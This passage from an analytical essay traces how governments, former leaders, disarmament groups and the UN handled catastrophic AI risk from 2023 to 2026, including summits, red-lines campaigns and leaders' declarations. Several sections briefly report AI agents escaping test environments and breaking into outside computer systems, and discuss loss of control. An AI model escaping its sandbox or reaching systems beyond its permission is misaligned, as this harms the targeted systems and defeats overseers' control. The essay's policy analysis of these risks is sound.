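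When African governments did discuss harm, they mostly meant disinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found hardly any sustained discussion of longer-term dangers, in which they include AI systems with the wrong goals and the concentration of power in a few companies or states. They suggest that near-term harms get more attention because they have identifiable victims and governments already know how to write laws against them. They also cite a shortage of money, but argue that safety should not wait, because disinformation has already disturbed African elections. They argue, too, that large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent.

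The study is limited as evidence about the summits. Iluobe and Selvan rated the documents by reading them, left out some material because of language barriers and did not compare Africa with richer regions. They acknowledge that other governments also put adoption first. Their results therefore make it likely that a larger African presence moved the agenda towards development, but do not show that African governments wanted to remove severe risk from it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul statement, which discusses both AI systems that evade human oversight and the needs of developing countries. Access to AI and catastrophic risk compete only for space and attention. The word "inclusivity", which Modi emphasised in his own speech, was also dropped during the negotiations over the New Delhi declaration.

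The number of countries involved probably mattered more than the views of any one region. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that having participants from more than 100 countries made consensus much harder to reach in Paris. Every additional government can object to a sentence, and a sceptical government has more to object to in a sentence about AI escaping control than in one about training workers.

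Doubts about the risk itself made it easier to leave out. The speaker in Paris who called existential risk science fiction evidently did not expect to offend the hosts. But doubt alone cannot explain the change, because it was already common at Bletchley Park, where governments still signed a warning about catastrophe. The evidence for the risk also grew stronger between the Seoul and New Delhi meetings, when developers added their safeguards against biological misuse.

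Governments remained willing to regulate harms they could see. On 10 February 2026, days before its summit, India announced strict rules that give companies as little as three hours to take down deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings made with AI).

### The technical work continued

Declarations are a poor measure of what governments do, and people who work on testing can point to much activity despite the softer language. The British institute continued to examine frontier models after it dropped "safety" from its name. Bengio's report appeared shortly before both the Paris and New Delhi summits. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Not all ministers had abandoned the older framing. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle,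 then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this work might do better away from the summits. He advised against trying to restore Bletchley's aims in New Delhi, because a meeting that covered extreme risks, economic growth and social harms would produce a diluted text on all of them. He thought the Trump administration would also more readily accept a narrow process, limited to the most advanced models and run by technical and security experts, since it would not require broad regulation. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted by Perrigo, argued that companies in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China build nearly all frontier systems, so those two countries could reach an agreement without most of the governments that came to New Delhi.

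This is good evidence that governments did not simply forget about severe risk, but it is less reassuring about the thresholds. Institutes can measure whether a model helps someone make a virus, but ministers in Seoul had also intended to jointly define how much help would be too much. Neither of the next two declarations contains such a definition, and companies continued to set the limits for their own products. The summits had also brought American and Chinese officials together, which a network of institutes from friendly countries does not do.

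In New Delhi, specialists discussed biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at side events, while political leaders hardly mentioned them in public. DGA Group reported that many of these specialists were already looking to other forums. The following week the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, was due to meet in Paris with at least 1,000 participants. Its board includes Andrew Yao, who had helped Russell found the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. The next official summit will take place in Switzerland in 2027.

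## Former presidents, ministers and ambassadors as campaigners

While governments were removing catastrophic risk from their summit declarations, politicians and diplomats who had left office were signing public warnings about it. They asked for treaties, an inspection agency and a ban on superintelligence, none of which governments had agreed to at Bletchley Park or Seoul. Many of them had spent years campaigning against nuclear weapons, and they brought their arguments and contacts to the campaign on AI.

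### The Elders and their list of threats

Nelson Mandela founded The Elders in 2007 as a small group of former leaders who would use their reputations to work for peace and human rights. When ChatGPT appeared, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, chaired the group, and Ban Ki-moon, a former UN Secretary-General, was a deputy chair. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, later succeeded Robinson.

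The Elders talked about existential threats before they took up AI. The former Mongolian president Elbegdorj (2023) recalled in *On existential threats, political leaders are not doing enough* that the group launched a five-year strategy at the unveiling of the 2023 Doomsday Clock, which shows how close the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* lists three existential threats: the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It mentions AI only as one of several technologies that leave leaders less time to decide in a nuclear crisis. The strategy also warns of a "precipice". *Nelson Mandela's organization, The Elders, backing x risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, raises the possibility that the word came from Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, but one common word is poor evidence of that.

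The Elders wrote their first statement on AI soon after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning about extinction on 30 May 2023, and they clearly drew on that warning, which they cited as "recent". They were also alarmed that heads of AI companies admitted to building systems nobody fully understood. They warned that without global regulation, AI's progress "poses an existential threat to humanity". They wanted a group of countries to ask the UN's International Law Commission, through the General Assembly, to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. They cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as models.

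On 15 February 2024, The Elders and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Duncan (2024), in *Former world leaders call for long-view leadership on threats to humanity*, counted more than 130 signatories. They included former British prime minister Gordon Brown, former Australian prime minister Julia Gillard, former IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei, and German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger of the Munich Security Conference's foundation.

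The signatories called for money for clean energy, new arms control talks, a pandemic treaty and the first steps towards international rules that would keep AI from becoming "a runaway risk". They were more tentative about AI's risks than The Elders had been in 2023, writing that "we do not yet know how significant" these will be (The Elders, 2024). Much of the opening closely follows The Elders' strategy, down to the phrase "set of threats that put all humanity at risk", so their staff probably wrote the first draft. The institute, whose largest gift had come from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, acted as a partner and supplied a website for signatures and a series of joint films.

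AI became a permanent part of The Elders' work more slowly than their first statement suggests. A 2025 edition of the group's strategy still listed only climate and nature, pandemics, nuclear weapons and conflict as programmes. By July 2026, the group had "dedicated programmes" on both AI and the nuclear threat, as Santos told an audience at the Vatican in *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*.

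Their description of the danger also changed. The Elders' programme web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives "AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons" as examples of existential threats. These are harms that people do with AI, rather than AI escaping their control. By April 2026 several members had also issued a joint call with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other experts. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* concerns military AI, surveillance, disinformation and data centres' use of water and electricity, and does not mention extinction. The group thanks the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for supporting its work on AI.

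### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

On 22 September 2025 the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a United Nations meeting in New York. Its signatories urged governments to agree on international limits on AI by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They warned of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, and said that AI would become increasingly hard to control.

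The signatories did not specify what the red lines should be. The organisers offered examples, including bans on AI that can launch nuclear weapons, score citizens' behaviour, copy itself without permission or keep running after people have lost control of it. But Global Call for AI Red Lines states that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. A former minister could therefore sign out of concern about mass surveillance while doubting that AI would ever copy itself. The organisers suggested enforcing the limits through a treaty, national laws and a technical body modelled on the IAEA.

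The campaign's organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley founded by Stuart Russell. Neither the campaign's website nor its launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names a funder. The idea's origin is clear, because the organisers cited as precedents the 2024 Beijing statement by Chinese and Western scientists and the promises companies made in Seoul.

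A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a shorter and more radical text. Nolan (2025) reported the launch that day in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met.

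The table lists foreign-policy figures whom the organisers named as signatories.

| Signatory | Former post | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights | Both |
| Juan Manuel Santos | President of Colombia | Red lines |
| Francisco Sagasti | President of Peru | Red lines |
| Enrico Letta | Prime minister of Italy | Red lines |
| Yanis Varoufakis | Finance minister of Greece | Red lines |
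| Csaba Kőrösi | President of the UN General Assembly | Red lines |
| Ahmet Üzümcü | Head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Red lines |
| Susan Rice | US national security adviser | Superintelligence |
| Mike Mullen | Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff | Superintelligence |
| Jon Wolfsthal | Senior director at the US National Security Council | Superintelligence |

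The red lines list is mostly European and Latin American, while the superintelligence list includes Americans who had worked on national security at the highest level. Rice and Mullen's reasons would be worth knowing because they had spent years judging threats, but Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes neither. Wolfsthal argued that developers must not release a technology that is as lethal as humanity and smarter until they know it cannot escape human control.

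The institute published an opinion poll alongside the statement. Max Tegmark, its president, said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 per cent supported the existing state of unregulated development, which is a different question. It also found that 64 per cent supported holding off on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

The two campaigns also make different demands on governments. A ban on AI that launches nuclear weapons would require a state to give up very little, while a ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies from pursuing their stated goal. Washington and Beijing had already accepted the principle of the nuclear ban in 2024. The red lines organisers had hoped governments would endorse some first limits in New Delhi in February 2026, but the declaration issued there contains none. Their remaining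 aim for 2026 was a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement that would open treaty negotiations.

### The argument from precedent

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in Time on 17 September 2026, Robinson and Üzümcü argue that the world has governed global risks before, "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases", and must now do the same for AI. Üzümcü is a Turkish diplomat who led the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague when it won the Nobel Peace Prize.

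Üzümcü's own career best supports this. The Hague inspectors have overseen the destruction of every chemical weapon that member states declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. In March 2026 the organisation also began listing ways AI might help someone make such weapons. An existing body with inspectors and a treaty can take on that part of the problem without waiting for a new one.

The two examples in Time, pandemics and nuclear weapons, are less encouraging, even in the view of people close to the article's authors. The Elders' strategy, which Robinson introduced as chair, states that the world is "less prepared for the next pandemic" and that efforts to prevent one are sluggish and fragmented. Two months before the article appeared, Santos signed a declaration that says "We failed" about humanity's chance to avoid living in fear of nuclear weapons.

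Both accounts can be true. Inspectors and treaties kept the number of nuclear states small, but did not remove the weapons from those that had them. A similar partial success with AI would limit the most dangerous systems to a few countries and companies. That might stop terrorists from using AI to make a virus, but it would do little about loss of control, since the companies most likely to build a system that escapes are the ones already in the lead.

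### The Vatican assembly

The declaration Santos signed came from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which met from 14 to 16 July 2026. More than 200 scientists, diplomats, religious leaders and people from the AI industry attended. The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence, and the signing took place on Rome's Capitoline Hill, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026).

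Disarmament groups had set up the assembly. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War initiated it with a group of laureates who had held an assembly on nuclear war the year before, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). Pugwash, whose scientists had argued with Soviet colleagues about missile defences in the 1960s, was an organising partner. Its report, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), describes the subject as the "new existential risks" that AI and nuclear weapons create together. The participants jointly adopted the assembly's text, and the published version names no drafter or funder.

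The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) prints the declaration in full. One of the declaration's claims is that AI could help to start a nuclear war. The signatories say this could happen because AI in warning and command systems leaves leaders less time to think, hackers can use AI against critical infrastructure, and disinformation destroys the trust that rivals need to negotiate. They therefore want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, a rule that no automated system makes the final decision to launch, and regular checks that nobody can use AI to manipulate nuclear forces.

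The second claim is that AI is itself a danger. The signatories compare the race to develop AI with the nuclear arms race and call it "equally dangerous". They demand that no organisation start fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, unless people can monitor and halt it. They also call on governments and companies to make a "coordinated slowdown" of frontier AI possible by setting up ways to verify it.

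Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the first danger but not the second, that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war. The signatories argue for the first in some detail but support the second mainly by pointing to job losses, concentrated power and the speed of development. These are serious problems, but they don't explain how AI could do that much harm.

Participants also gave the two claims unequal attention. In his speech, Santos focused on growing arsenals, threats by Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump, and AI in nuclear decisions. He mentioned AI's other threats only in general terms. In *The responsibility of scientists*, the physicist Rovelli (2026) presented the declaration as part of a campaign against rearmament and hardly discussed AI.

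### How disarmament circles took up AI

Some nuclear specialists had connected the two subjects years before the assembly. Angela Kane, the former UN disarmament chief, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, as did Andy Weber, who had run American defence programmes against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Carl Robichaud, who managed grants on nuclear weapons at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, also signed, as did both of Longview's chief executives.

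In November 2023, the European Leadership Network, a London think tank whose members include former ministers and military chiefs, published an early attempt to apply nuclear lessons to newer technologies. *Existential threats beyond the bomb* (Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest, 2023) treated nuclear weapons as the first man-made global catastrophic threat and the model for understanding later ones. It proposed tracking the critical supplies behind AI and synthetic biology as inspectors track uranium. Seifert co-directed the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and Duforest was a disarmament consultant.

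The nuclear and AI campaigns also overlapped in their meetings. In July 2025 about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts organised the first laureates' assembly, in Chicago. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists the hosts as Pugwash, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Outrider Foundation and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. The laboratory also endorsed the red lines call. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, the participants asked states to discuss the military implications of AI, and a year later the assembly's title included AI.

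The 2026 declaration evidently extends an earlier declaration on nuclear war to AI. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, closes with Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", followed by a sentence about the survival of future generations. The 2026 declaration ends with the same quotation and sentence.

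Disarmament campaigners may have had their own reason to present the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons together. AI gets far more attention, and the link could help the older cause regain some. Santos complained at the Vatican that hundreds of thousands had once marched against nuclear weapons, while the issue now "barely flickers on the radar of public consciousness".

Specialists in this network disagree about how much of their experience applies to AI. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin agrees that the nuclear and AI arms races are connected but argues that they need different instruments. States can dismantle warheads, but AI is already part of intelligence analysis, military planning and ordinary software. Gryazin would start with hotlines, advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and a way to report AI incidents,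 because governments could introduce these while still negotiating a treaty. He also mentions an OpenAI agent that had recently escaped a test environment and reached outside systems. He thinks this shows that promises about a model's behaviour are not enough, though not that a language model could break into nuclear command.

These are sensible measures against the first danger, because they give leaders time to check whether a warning is real. They would help less with the second, because by the time somebody knows that an AI system is out of control and can use a hotline, it may be too late to stop it.

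### Control AI at Westminster

In Britain, the campaign group Control AI sought support from parliamentarians. In The Spectator Australia's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), the group says that over a hundred British parliamentarians have backed its statement, which recognises a risk of extinction from AI and calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security. The supporters include Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary who helped found the European Leadership Network, and Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative former environment minister. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, backs Control AI.

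The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, including one on whether to seek an international moratorium. The Lords suits this kind of campaign because many former ministers sit there for life. They can require a serving minister to answer them in public, though they can't force the government to act. At least two peers, Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023.

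Control AI wants the government to acknowledge the danger openly, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and build an international coalition to ban it worldwide. Its article notes that Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit software flaws without human direction, and concludes that "AI systems themselves are threats, not just humans". Mythos certainly makes some attacks easier, but a model that completes a task on its own has not necessarily chosen the task, and a claim about extinction depends on AI choosing its own tasks. The group's comparison with the early stage of a pandemic is stronger. In February 2020 the number of Covid cases mattered less than how fast it was doubling, and the length of tasks that AI can complete has also been doubling, every few months.

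Control AI itself said that Downing Street had "not yet caught up", and its hundred parliamentary supporters made up well under a tenth of the two houses. But its position had been fringe in 2023, when no government supported its criteria for an "excellent" summit, and three years later a former defence secretary signed its statement.

### What the signatures are worth

Signatures from former leaders add little to the evidence that AI is dangerous. Robinson, Santos and Letta are not computer scientists, and The Elders' first statement openly relied on what AI company heads and the Center for AI Safety had said. If the scientists are wrong, the former presidents who trusted them are wrong for the same reason. Üzümcü and ElBaradei are experts in inspecting dangerous technology, but that expertise doesn't extend to whether AI will become uncontrollable.

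The number of signatures also overstates how many people the warnings have persuaded. Robinson alone signed at least six texts on AI between 2023 and April 2026, including the scientists' statement from Venice. Organisers benefit from large numbers and famous names, and can interpret support generously. The red lines campaign lists J. D. Vance among leaders who have backed binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

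Former leaders are most useful for their access. The Elders regard private meetings with heads of government as one of their main methods, and a president is more likely to meet with Santos than with an AI researcher. Former leaders can also say things that a serving minister, who has to think about investors and relations with Washington, might avoid. Being out of office also makes their support easy to give, because none of them would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence or explain to voters why a rival country had ignored it.

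Private diplomacy leaves few records, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it works. The red lines organisers report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in their first six months, but these figures don't measure changes in policy. Rovelli points to an encouraging case from the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged that scientists had made him more aware of the nuclear danger. No serving head of government has publicly credited The Elders, the red lines call or the Vatican declaration in the same way.

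## The United Nations and the leaders' declarations of 2026

In September 2026, as heads of government gathered at the United Nations in New York, leaders from 20 countries publicly called for tighter control of the most advanced AI. Seven months earlier, the New Delhi summit had ended with a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, had been repeating the scientists' warning at the UN since 2023.

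### The warning reaches the UN

On 12 June 2023 Guterres told reporters that alarm about generative AI was loudest among the people who had built it, who had declared it an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He was evidently paraphrasing, and strengthening, a sentence that the Center for AI Safety had published 13 days earlier. The Center had asked governments to give extinction from AI priority "alongside" nuclear war, which does not mean that the two are equally dangerous. Guterres also said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one.

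Britain used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the body's first formal meeting on AI that July, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired it, and Guterres spoke first, followed by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. Zeng spoke directly about human extinction and said that people had not yet given a future superintelligence any practical reason to protect them.

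Of China, the United States and Russia, China came closest to naming loss of control. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted testing and early warning so that AI would not escape human control, with the UN coordinating the work. The American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, focused on human rights and warned states against using AI to censor or repress people. Russia's Dmitry Polyanskiy doubted that the Council should be discussing AI and preferred several years of expert debate elsewhere.

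### From an agency to a scientific panel

Guterres appointed an advisory body of experts that autumn, with Ian Bremmer and Zeng among its members. In September 2024 they decided against recommending an agency for the time being. They wrote that if the risks became more serious, states might need an institution with powers to monitor and verify. As a first step, they proposed a scientific panel, which governments agreed to in the Global Digital Compact that month.

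The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do, and their mandate does not cover military AI. The panel is much closer to the IPCC than to the IAEA because it has no inspectors and no right to enter laboratories.

Meanwhile, the United States reversed its position. The Biden administration had led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. That December Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. When the Council discussed AI again in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said Washington would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of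 AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The danger was no longer new to the Council by then. At the same 2025 meeting, which led to no new commitment, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, recalled that managing nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding, according to the Stimson Center. Yoshua Bengio put "loss of human control" first among the risks he described, ahead of bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

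### September 2026, day by day

Between May and July 2026, AI agents built by leading companies escaped from tests and broke into real computer systems. On 7 September, Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wanted independent checks and agreed limits on advanced AI.

On 16 September Guterres told reporters that the world faced "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). In 2023 he had attributed the word "existential" to AI's developers, but now he was speaking for himself. He also used the word more loosely than Bostrom had, since hardly anyone thinks inequality could end the human species. His list shows that he considered uncontrolled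 AI one of the gravest problems facing governments, but not necessarily that he expected it to cause extinction.

He repeated the list the next day in an interview with the Associated Press. *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems* (Lederer, 2026) reports that he wanted national leaders to analyse these threats "very seriously". Trump, by contrast, had just played down the danger from AI, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*.

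On Monday 21 September, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Norway and Finland published their leaders' call. Aguirre (2026) describes both events in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a summary of the week for the Future of Life Institute.

In his last address to the General Assembly, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. The speech also covered wars, climate change and the UN's own failings (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). Macron and Stubb argued for stronger controls, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

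In the General Assembly's debate, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, two months before ChatGPT's release, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The count measures interest in AI rather than fear of it, because many speakers asked for access to the technology.

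### The Security Council session of 23 September

France held the Council's presidency that month and called a meeting of ministers on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". It was the Council's first session devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI was a matter for the Council because it gives more people the expertise to make cyber, biological and chemical weapons.

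Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, was the first of four outside speakers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed him in the chamber. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, were due to speak by video, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

Bengio criticised the industry most harshly. He told ambassadors that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had "no convincing technical solutions". He acknowledged that many people saw the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes his answer to executives who say competition prevents them from slowing down: "They can." He blamed the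 race on the companies' choices.

This argument is persuasive about any one company, which could delay a model, but less persuasive about all of them together, because a company that slows down alone does little to reduce the danger if its rivals continue.

Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", in remarks quoted by Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions on their own. The speakers' proposals differed more than their warnings did, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows:

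- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for sharing new threats. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that people can monitor it and keep it safe.
- Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to verify one another's commitments.
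- Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked in July, wanted developers to be required to share full records of what their agents do.

Delangue disagreed with the others about the main danger. He thought it was "asymmetry", in which attackers, a few companies or a few countries have powerful AI and everyone else goes without. He warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of machines as if they were people could frighten the public, and said such stories should not drive decisions. He proposed more open-source AI, which would also benefit his company, whose business depends on open models. This would help defenders, but it would not address the concern raised at Bletchley Park about models that anyone can download.

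The governments disagreed more than the guest speakers did. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the session, said that AI's abilities should not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and he wanted common rules under the UN. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the session gives the other positions. China's Fu Cong called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The British foreign secretary, Miliband, said that people would get AI's benefits only once regulation was in place. Russia's delegate, Alexander Lepkin, accepted that humans must control AI, but he wanted each state to decide how and wanted any dialogue limited to governments, which would exclude three of the day's four guests.

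Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause. He warned that international discussion "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was milder than his "totally reject" of the year before, because he now objected to where the discussion might lead rather than to the discussion itself. But the practical effect was the same, because the United States can veto any Council resolution, which made a binding measure impossible. The briefing itself required members only to give speeches.

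The next day Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up their own dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Incident reporting was one of the measures that Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all requested. The American government evidently had no objection to it when it was arranged directly with Beijing rather than through an international body.

### A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The leaders' call of 21 September came from Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, whose terms as foreign minister had overlapped from 2008 to 2011. Three other signatories were former foreign ministers of Ireland, Latvia and Kazakhstan, and three more were serving foreign ministers.

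The full text, in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. It has one demand for each of three groups:

1. Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
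3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

Reports gave different totals for the signatories. At launch, 22 leaders had signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Aguirre wrote of "22 countries", counting each signatory as a country. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. The call was still open to other leaders, so another country may have joined overnight, or the article may have counted Finland twice.

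The 20 signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. They were mostly asking for restraint from companies based in other countries, so they gave up little themselves. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less admitted this when the broadcaster NRK asked him what an appeal would change. He conceded that it was a fair question, but said there was no other solution when a few companies in a few countries led the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

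In the call, the leaders wrote that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security" and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They did not use the terms "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". They also made no comparison with nuclear weapons, although two of the countries involved, South Africa and Kazakhstan, are the standard examples of states that gave such weapons up.

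Yet the leaders' demands in 2026 went further than the voluntary measures of Bletchley Park, where governments did use the word "catastrophic". The leaders asked for compulsory testing and raised the possibility of an institution with some of the functions that Kissinger and Allison had wanted. A government can support both out of concern about cyberattacks alone, without taking a position on whether AI might cause human extinction. The plainer language probably made it easier to bring together leaders as different as Pedro Sánchez of Spain and the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates.

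Stubb and Støre used stronger language in the announcement they issued with it. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the aim as keeping the most advanced models under humanity's control, and cites Guterres's description of uncontrolled AI as an existential risk. The two men therefore used the existential framing to explain their initiative but kept it out of the text that others had to sign.

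The leaders call testing "mandatory" but address this demand to companies, when a legislature would have to make it mandatory. In the paragraph on governments, they ask for coordinated standards but do not mention legislation. The third demand is also weaker than it may sound. States would "explore" an institution that would call a meeting if a model crossed a threshold, but nobody would have to stop training the model.

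NRK's summary, taken from the Norwegian news agency NTB, describes a tougher proposal, in which a body could summon states that cross the limits, as a court might. In the English and Finnish versions, the technology crosses a threshold and states then meet to discuss it. A quotation from Stubb also differs between languages. In Finnish he says that people can compete, cooperate or withdraw, while in the Norwegian report the last option is to slow development down. He prefers cooperation in both, but only in the Norwegian version does he prefer it to a slowdown, which several company heads were requesting at the time.

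### The Paris declaration of 9 November

Seven weeks later Macron invited about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers to a meeting, some in person at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The only subject was AI safety, which had been a side issue at his 2025 summit.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories. They were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society organisations. The civil society signatories were Bengio's research organisation LawZero, the safety groups SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, and Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations. Ifri is one of Europe's best-known foreign-policy institutes, and its field had little contact with AI safety groups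 before ChatGPT.

| | Call for control, 21 September | Paris declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies |
| The danger | "serious risks to safety and security" | Misuse, including for weapons of mass destruction, and "loss of control" |
| Testing before release | "mandatory" | Support for independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
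| Stopping a model | Nothing specific | Companies will install ways to shut down models "within their control" |
| International body | UN members should explore creating one | Signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The Paris signatories used the vocabulary of AI safety research to describe the danger. They cited risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control", whereas negotiators at Bletchley Park had agreed on "unintended issues of control". They also wanted to share information about "AI control incidents". As in September, the words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear.

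However, they promised less on testing and institutions than the leaders had demanded in September. The most likely reason is that companies were also signing, and OpenAI or Microsoft could hardly accept open-ended duties. The strictest passage commits everyone to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities set or recognise those standards. The American government did not sign, so the duties of the largest companies on the list depend largely on what it decides to require. Those companies already have duties under the EU's AI Act where they sell in Europe.

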